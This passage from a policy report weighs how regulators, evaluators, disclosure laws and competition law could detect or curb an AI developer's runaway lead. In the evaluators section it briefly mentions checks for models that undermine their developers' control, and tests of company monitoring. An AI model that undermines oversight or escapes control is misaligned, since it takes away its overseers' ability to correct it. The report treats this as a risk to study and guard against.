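after $t$ years to reach the same capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the improvement from better training algorithms at about threefold a year. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, are worth another factor of three. Together these would make nine. The table starts from a model exactly at California's threshold and shows how much compute would match it later. Sixfold is an assumed middle case.

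| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Sixfold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Ninefold | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ |

After two years, reaching the same capability takes one ninth of the compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, and one thirty-sixth if it improves sixfold. At the sixfold rate, a model as capable as one that California now regulates would fall below even the EU's lower compute threshold in about fifteen months.

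This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep dangerous models from small developers. It matters less for spotting a supercompetitor, which would probably use enough compute to remain above any threshold, but its rivals would be above the threshold too. Suppose that two developers each train with $10^{27}$ operations, but one has secretly found methods that are thirty-six times as efficient. Its model is as good as one that would take its rival $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ operations to train, yet both would report the same number. Training compute also leaves out the compute that a developer uses to run its models, which may matter more once those models do the research.

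Regulators can revise the thresholds. The European Commission may change its own and may also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates every year. A formula that updated the thresholds automatically would be quicker, but it would need a current value for $r$. The leader knows best how far training efficiency has improved, and has the strongest reason to keep that secret.

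### What the law makes developers disclose

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the act's timetable allows the Commission to fine developers for breaches from August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties, including by sending the Commission's AI Office reports that the public does not see.

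It is doubtful whether this covers a model that never leaves the company. The duties apply when a developer places a model on the European market, and the act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that does AI research inside the company, but a regulator could answer that the model is essential to the next product.

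California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use themselves. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the same office within fifteen days.

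New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Charnock and colleagues list the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the European code among the rules that require private periodic reports. Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier-AI measure, SB 315.

SB 53 was not written to detect a lead, and a company could easily comply with it while building one. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company whose internal models were doubling their research output every month might truthfully report that this risk was low, and it would not have to disclose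 how far ahead of its rivals it was.

The definition of a large developer leaves another gap. It requires annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fuller duties would not apply to a company that lived on investors' money and sold nothing. Such a company is one of the likelier places for a supercompetitor to develop in secret. These laws cover state projects even less, because the AI Act excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and no American state can inspect a classified federal programme.

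Lawsuits can uncover information that the disclosure laws miss, but usually only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He calls it one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the full extent of the risk unknown. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI developer has faced the same problem. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's office could demand internal documents that no regulator routinely receives.

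### Employees who speak up

An employee could reveal a secret deployment. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act.

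The Californian protection, though, covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who assigns chips to projects might be the first to notice that most of them had moved from customers to an unannounced model, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. Building a large lead is not illegal. Legislators could close this gap without outlawing large leads, by requiring developers to report any large internal deployment. Hiding one would then be illegal, and the general law would protect a worker who reported it.

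### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as part of his call for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since done so in quite different ways.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR will have "employee-like access" and will publish its own risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which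 METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate one narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier for now, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without permission. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But banks do not choose their examiners, who report to a regulator that can punish the bank.

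OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each for a separate purpose:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
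- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's for METR. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as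 essential.

Critics have compared this with what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that they do not have employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz grants that the programme may well satisfy those commitments.

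Whether these reviews would reveal a lead depends more on what they examine than on their terms. OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch misbehaviour. A perfectly obedient model would pass, even if it put OpenAI years ahead of everyone else. Of the published work, METR's study of research speed at Anthropic comes much closer to measuring a lead. That study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it.

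That study also ran into the hardest problem with this kind of monitoring when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

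Both of his reasons are plausible, and they show how safety and competition can conflict. Publishing the roadmap might speed up the whole field, while keeping it secret slows diffusion and so protects whatever lead Anthropic has. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full version without passing it to rivals. So could a single evaluator working inside several developers, who could then say whether any of them was pulling ahead of the others. METR is the obvious candidate, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company would have to agree to the comparison.

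Government testers have no guaranteed access either. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), although the two had worked together previously.

### From a warning to a response

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer it might incriminate. METR reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report, which rested largely on Anthropic's unpublished tests, its own monitoring for acceleration and a survey of its staff. Reviewers can learn a great deal this way if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could choose which documents to hand over. Checking a developer's claims against outside records would help. If it said that it used a tenth of its compute for research, its cloud provider's logs and its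 income from customers should be roughly consistent with that. SB 53 also penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though a developer could mislead people about its lead without making one.

Evaluators need time as well as access. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An observer of a supercompetitor could be in a worse position, because the best tools for reading its records might be available only from the supercompetitor itself.

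Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. If two models score 97% and 99%, the second may be slightly better or vastly better, and the scores don't show which. Indexes that combine many tests postpone this problem by giving more weight to harder tests as models near the maximum on easier ones. New tests can also measure how long or how cheaply a model works, which has no fixed maximum. The messy tasks that METR worried about are the hardest to replace, because people have to grade them and may disagree.

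The warning could still come too late. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected this year's speed-up to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Well-informed people can be wrong about a change already under way. Eleven weeks of data was a reasonable basis for a study in 2026, but at the fastest rate in the earlier simple model, the leader would become about eight times as capable in eleven weeks. At that rate, evaluators would have to monitor continuously, reading figures as the developer produces them.

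There is no agreed response to an alarm. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Under this arrangement, Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether it has been reached.

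Triggers fixed in advance are the usual answer. Legislators or the developers themselves would agree on what to measure, who measures it, and what follows at each level. They can start with mild consequences, because early signs are unreliable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the developers under observation have a runaway lead. A sudden shift of compute into research appears in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the others. When it appears, the chance that the developer really has a runaway lead is

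$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 14\%$$

That chance is too low to justify stopping a company's work, but high enough to send in auditors. If an audit catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a second alarm raises the chance to about 75%. This holds only if the errors in the two sources of evidence are independent. If the developer supplied misleading data to both, either a second alarm or a clean result would add very little evidence.

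Someone must also have the power to act on a trigger. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive the summaries on internal use, but SB 53 does not let it halt a training run or make a developer share a model. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests requiring that any model a company uses internally also be for sale to anyone. The rule is simple to state, but as she notes, a third party would have to verify that companies followed it. Developers may accept such terms more readily while their models are similarly capable, since any of them could still fall behind.

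## Competition law against a dominant AI company

Competition authorities have stronger powers than any office that now receives reports on frontier AI. They can demand a company's internal documents, stop it from buying a rival and, in the United States, ask a court to break it up. American authorities mostly rely on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a company to monopolise a market, and the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A company does not break either law just by being far ahead. This is a serious limitation, because a supercompetitor might get ahead simply by having better AI.

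### How a monopoly case works

An authority first has to define the market it thinks the company dominates. Economists usually test a proposed market by imagining that a single firm sold everything in it and raised the price by, say, 5%. If the firm would lose money because too many customers left, those customers must have good substitutes outside the proposed market, which is therefore too narrow.

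Suppose that the price is 1, the profit on each sale is $m$, and the firm raises the price by $x$. It keeps a fraction $1-\ell$ of its sales and now earns $m+x$ on each, so the rise pays only if $(1-\ell)(m+x)$ is at least $m$. That means

$$\ell \le \frac{x}{x+m}$$

A 5% price rise is profitable for a firm with a 50% profit margin only if the firm loses less than about 9% of its sales. If more than one customer in eleven would respond by switching from paid frontier models to free open-weight ones, the market has to include the open-weight models, which lowers the leader's share.

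Judging dominance by market share works reasonably well for a company that sells chatbots, but not for a supercompetitor. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any cognitive task, the market for it would be the entire economy. A company could then have a modest share of every market it had entered and be growing fast in all of them. Counting only AI models can also make an industry look more competitive than it is. Marciniak notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that several rival models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

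The authority then has to show that the company has monopoly power, usually from a large share of the market that rivals can't easily win back. In the American case against Google, the company's share of searches was about 90%. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or so was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. He reached 90% for Alcoa by leaving out recycled metal and by counting the aluminium that the company used in its own products as well as what it sold. If a court likewise counted an AI developer's internal use of its models, it might find a monopoly that doesn't show up in sales figures.

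Finally, the authority has to show unlawful conduct. The Supreme Court held in *Grinnell* (1966) that a company breaks the law if it wilfully acquires or maintains monopoly power, but not if it grows through a superior product, business skill or historical accident. In *Trinko* (2004) the court added that charging monopoly prices is legal, because the prospect of charging them encourages companies to innovate. This is sensible in ordinary markets, where a drug company that finds the only cure for a disease, for example, shouldn't have to fear prosecution for it.

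A supercompetitor could use the same defence. If a developer used its AI to build better AI, and used that AI to design better drugs and chips than anyone else, it would have won at every step by having the better product. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google relying on this principle in its appeal: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." To win a case, an authority would need evidence of exclusion, such as contracts that kept customers from using rivals. It would not have to prove that the rivals would have succeeded, because an appeals court held in the *Microsoft* case of 2001 that a monopolist can be liable for suppressing a competitive threat at an early stage.

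American law also rarely requires a monopolist to share what it has with rivals. One narrow exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), covers a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival to harm that rival. The exception would not cover a developer that had never sold its best model, because it would have no such arrangement to end.

### European and British rules

European law also allows a company to become dominant by being better, but it puts more duties on the company afterwards. The European Union and Britain have since added rules for large digital companies that apply before anyone proves an abuse.

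| Law | Which companies it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act | Those with monopoly power | No exclusionary conduct; high prices alone are legal |
| EU ban on abuse of dominance | Dominant ones, presumed at a 50% share | No exclusion of rivals and no unfair prices or terms |
| EU Digital Markets Act | "Gatekeepers", presumed from their size and at least 45 million monthly EU users | A fixed list of duties, such as not favouring their own products in rankings |
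| UK strategic market status | Large firms with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity | Rules that the regulator writes for each firm |

Europe is also more willing than America to make a dominant company deal with others. The EU's top court has traditionally required this only if a rival could not do business without access. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, it relaxed that condition for platforms built for other companies to use. A developer that sells access to its models through a programming interface might well fall under the relaxed rule, but one that kept its models to itself probably would not.

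The Digital Markets Act covers listed services, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but AI models are not a separate category. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI assistants, and whether chatbot providers may receive its search data. The act is therefore already relevant to AI that reaches consumers through a phone or a search engine. However, the act decides which companies to regulate partly by how many users their services have, and an AI that a company used only internally would have no users under that test.

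Britain's system can be adapted to each company, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to look at least five years ahead to decide whether market power is entrenched. This is difficult in AI, where the leading model can change within months. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search. The designation included Google's AI-written search summaries but left out its Gemini assistant for the time being.

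### Measuring concentration

Merger cases start with some arithmetic. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds the squares of all the market shares, in percentage points:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Four developers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest buys the smallest, its share becomes 50% and the index rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The increase of 800 is twice the product of the two merging firms' shares (2 × 40 × 10).

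The American agencies' merger guidelines date from 2023, and the Trump administration kept them when it took over in 2025. Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either brings it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The example easily meets all three conditions. Even if the developer with 40% bought a rival with 2%, the agencies would presume harm, since the merger would add 160 to the index. The companies could still try to convince a court that their merger was harmless.

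The index can miss a concentrated industry. Corrigan puts cloud market shares in early 2024 at 31% for Amazon, 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. The squares of those shares add up to 1,658. If every other provider had 2%, the total would be 1,726, so the market that most AI developers depend on for compute would fall just short of "highly concentrated".

A concentration index based on sales can also fail to show a lead in unreleased AI. Suppose that four developers sell the same amount of AI work, which gives an index of 2,500. One of them also does nine times as much work for itself as it sells, using models it doesn't sell. If an authority counts that work as well, the leader has 10 of the 13 units, or about 77%, and the index is about 6,100. Even these figures would be too low if the leader's internal models were better, because the count treats every unit of work as equally good.

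Some takeovers would not change the index. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product. Its market share was zero, so a leader could have bought it without raising the index, whatever the startup's researchers had discovered. The index would also stay the same if a leader bought companies in medicine, shipping and farming, where it had not competed before. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies examine a series of acquisitions together, but the agencies would have to explain how the series harmed competition without relying on the index.

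### Partnerships and staff-hiring deals

Large technology companies have often gained influence over AI developers without buying them. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, partly in cloud credits. Corrigan reports that Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and could use its models in Microsoft products. Microsoft would also take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. The two companies have since loosened these terms.

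In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, published a study of this partnership and of Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue and some rights of consultation or control, while the developers had promised to spend much of the money on their partners' clouds. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and expensive for a developer to change clouds. The deals could also give cloud companies access to technical and business information that their rivals could not see.

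The CMA examined the same three partnerships and did not block any of them. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so there was no merger to review. The CMA also approved Microsoft's hiring deal with Inflection AI, but that decision may matter more in future because the CMA treated the deal as a merger. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but lacked the power to review it.

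American companies must notify the antitrust agencies before most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million. A company can avoid this requirement by combining a non-exclusive licence with job offers, even if the deal leaves little of the original company behind. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq that brought over its chief executive and other key staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. The Justice Department has since asked whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If it did, Nvidia may have used its dominant product to push into a newer market.

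The FTC also confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though not over market power; the investigation concerns risks to consumers rather than the cloud partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A senior FTC official said the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts (The Pulse of NH, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). It is also investigating METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The FTC could demand documents that happened to reveal a large lead, but a lead would not itself be a violation.

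AI users have brought a proposed antitrust class action that accuses the leading platforms of collaborating illegally. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reports that a federal judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. But the complaint is about companies working together, not about one company getting far ahead of the others, which is the danger from a supercompetitor.

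### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts millions of open-source models, datasets and applications, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that run such models. Because the two companies mainly sell different things, the deal barely changes the concentration index for either market. But it could still harm competition if Nvidia used one business to weaken its rivals in the other.

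According to NDTV, the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI and how it might use the platform against rivals. For example, Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face run well on its own chips first and delay support for chips from AMD or Google. Developers might then buy more Nvidia chips, but Nvidia would have to weigh the profit from those sales against the users it would lose to other platforms. Nvidia would risk little if developers had no other platform to use, which may be why officials have also asked about Hugging Face's competitors.

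The deal could also affect how quickly a leader's rivals catch up, since developers get many open-weight models from Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and clouds, and not to require Nvidia's own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. That promise is easier to break than a court order, but if the Justice Department found a problem, it could seek a settlement that made the promise binding, or sue to block the deal. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

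The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers. Each purchase is small compared with Nvidia's chip business, but together they give Nvidia more control over how other companies use its chips. The investigation may still end without any action.

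### The Google search case

The case against Google is the clearest evidence so far of what an American court will do about a technology monopoly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but it still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser.

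Mehta refused to order that sale in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and browser, and also for its Gemini app so that Google could not secure the same position in AI. He ordered Google to give qualified rivals some of its search data and to supply them with search results. Google can still pay to be the default, although Mehta later limited such contracts to one year. He was cautious partly because AI chatbots had become a threat to Google's search business during the case.

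Both sides have appealed. Google objects to sharing its data and results with rivals (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Federal and state authorities want the court to reverse Mehta's decision to allow revenue-sharing payments (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). Several competitors and academics support the authorities, and argue that the "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search (Koenig, 2026, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*). Google and the Justice Department have asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

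A judge in Virginia has also refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, though she ordered the company to open it up. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* that the Justice Department may appeal. Both judges rejected a breakup even though they had found that Google broke the law. A court would be even less likely to break up an AI company that had got ahead by better research alone.

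### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows how much a leading developer could harm a customer without taking over any company itself. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models.

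OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor. But Cursor did not depend on OpenAI's models. They accounted for about 5% of user traffic, Cursor's chief executive said, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and Anthropic promised to keep adding compute for its own models on Cursor. A court would have had little reason to intervene, since Cursor's users had other good models to choose from.

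The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that more developers will get access to OpenAI's advanced Astra models, with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two unconfirmed motives suggested by TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and SpaceX may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

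Each company had something to offer the other, but a supercompetitor might not need anything from its customers. If only one developer had a model good enough for programming, it could use the same contract clause to ruin a $60 billion business. American law might not prevent this, because the developer could point to the buyer's past breaches as a legitimate reason.

### Which remedies would reduce a lead

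Separation is the most drastic remedy. Corrigan suggests splitting the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the rest of each company. These companies' own AI developers would then have to pay for compute like everyone else, and could no longer be funded by cloud profits. This would put Google on a more equal footing with Anthropic, but would not restrain a developer that already rents its compute and has better models.

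A court could instead split the developer itself. Models can be copied, so both successors could start with the same weights. But each would have only half the chips and staff, and thieves would have twice as many places to steal the weights from. The court would also have to stop the two companies from quietly working together.

Compulsory access would keep the leading company intact but require it to sell or license what it has. The 1956 settlement between AT&T and the American government is an encouraging precedent. AT&T had to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge, and the settlement also brought out inventions that AT&T had kept back to protect its business, including the answering machine. Watzinger and colleagues found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, which Corrigan credits to the licensing, but no increase within telecommunications, where AT&T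 could still shut out competitors.

A duty to sell access to a model is harder to enforce than a duty to license a patent. The leader could set a price that nobody would pay, or say it had no spare chips, so a regulator would have to set prices and capacity. Some people have already proposed utility-style rules to stop cloud companies from charging some customers more than others. The regulator would also have to decide whether rivals could train their models on the leader's outputs, as xAI did with OpenAI's. Allowing this would help rivals catch up, but it would reduce the leader's reward for making a better model and might spread dangerous abilities.

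Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Cloud providers often charge for moving data elsewhere, and the EU will ban such charges from January 2027. These rules help when there are several good suppliers, but they cannot create a rival to a leader that is far ahead.

Data sharing probably matters less in AI than in search, because AI developers gain less from user data. Data portability could still be useful if assistants accumulate detailed information about their users. Without portability, someone might stay with a worse assistant because it has a record of years of their work.

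Another part of the AT&T settlement is more relevant to a supercompetitor. It barred AT&T from entering any industry outside telecommunications, so it could not use its profits and inventions to gain an advantage in other industries. A similar limit could keep a leading developer from using its best AI to take over its customers' markets. But the authorities would have to define where the developer's business ended, which is difficult when its product can do almost any cognitive task. Customers would also lose the cheaper drugs or machines it might have made.

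### Speed, national champions and scale

The most common objection is that competition cases take too long. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and Mehta chose his remedies nearly five years later. The AT&T settlement took seven years. In the simple model above, with $g_0 = 0.5$ and $k = d$ (the point where a lead first has no limit), the lead would grow more than elevenfold in the time it took the Google case to reach remedies.

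Other tools are faster. The CMA took about nine months to give Google strategic market status, during which the same lead would grow by about 45%. Authorities can also order a company to stop while they investigate. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority suspended terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, about two months after Meta announced them. Merger review can act even earlier, by stopping a deal before it closes. Corrigan prefers rules set in advance because a lawsuit usually covers only one company, but he concedes it is unclear which American agency would enforce them.

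Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Large technology companies argue that only they can compete with China, and that the government should not weaken them. According to NDTV, when asked about Nvidia, a Justice Department spokesperson said the department would prioritise "advancement of Super Intelligence for the betterment of the American people." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is close to President Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, though there is no sign that Trump has been involved in the investigation.

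Corrigan accepts that large companies are better equipped to compete abroad, but he thinks protecting them would make them complacent. He compares them to the American carmakers that lost ground to smaller, more efficient Japanese cars in the 1970s. DeepSeek similarly surprised American developers by building efficient models with fewer chips. He also notes that most of a company's ability to develop AI would stay in the country after a breakup.

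These are good arguments against sheltering a company from ordinary competition. They are less convincing if AI research is already speeding itself up. In that case, dividing the leader's chips could slow the leader at once, while the benefits of more varied research might take years to appear. A government that expected a foreign rival to take the lead would probably not accept that risk, even if it fully agreed with Corrigan about complacency.

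Competition law can also sacrifice the benefits of scale. AT&T's monopoly profits paid for research at Bell Labs that contributed to the semiconductor, radar and the laser. Corrigan cites a well-known finding that innovation rises with competition until competition becomes too intense, then falls because companies have less money for research and rivals copy them more easily. Training a frontier model is so expensive that ten equal developers might be unable to afford what three can.

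More competition could also add to the pressure to skimp on safety, and competition law may discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down together.

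## Agreements among developers to slow down

A pacing agreement among developers to slow or delay frontier AI development could relieve the pressure to skimp on safety and might also restrain the research feedback loop. The people who proposed one in 2026 mainly wanted time to make AI safe. The terms would determine whether an agreement also held back a supercompetitor, since some would shrink the leader's advantage and others would protect or even widen it.

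### What an agreement could limit

In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight describes limits that developers could agree on, such as capping the compute they use for training, restricting how they structure their training runs, or limiting their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into software at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it.

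The loosest option is to hold back only releases. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

These limits would affect a lead in different ways. In the simple model from earlier, suppose the leader's capability grows through its own research at a rate of 3 a year and the follower's at a rate of 1. The follower also copies at a rate of $d = 2$. The leader's extra research speed is then $g = 2$, and the follower settles at 50% of the leader's level.

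The table shows where the follower would settle if both developers kept an agreement for long enough. The rates are invented, but the ranking of the results does not depend on them.

| Agreement | What changes | Follower's level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| Both hold back releases | Copying slows from 2 to 0.5 | 20% |
| Both stop all development, including copying | Neither improves | 50% |
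| Both halve their research rates | $g$ falls from 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Neither may research faster than the follower does now | $g$ falls to 0 | Close to 100% |

If the leader holds back releases, the follower suffers because it has fewer of the leader's products to learn from. The leader also loses income, which is not included in the model. If all developers stop completely, their order stays the same. A shared limit on the speed of development closes the gap because only the leader has to slow down.

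A limit on AI-led research would matter most if the research feedback loop is strong. It could weaken the loop enough that a developer's lead stabilizes instead of growing indefinitely. This limit is also the hardest to define. For instance, developers would have to agree on whether it covers AI that writes the code for an experiment or only AI that decides which experiment to run.

### Outsiders, cheating and endings

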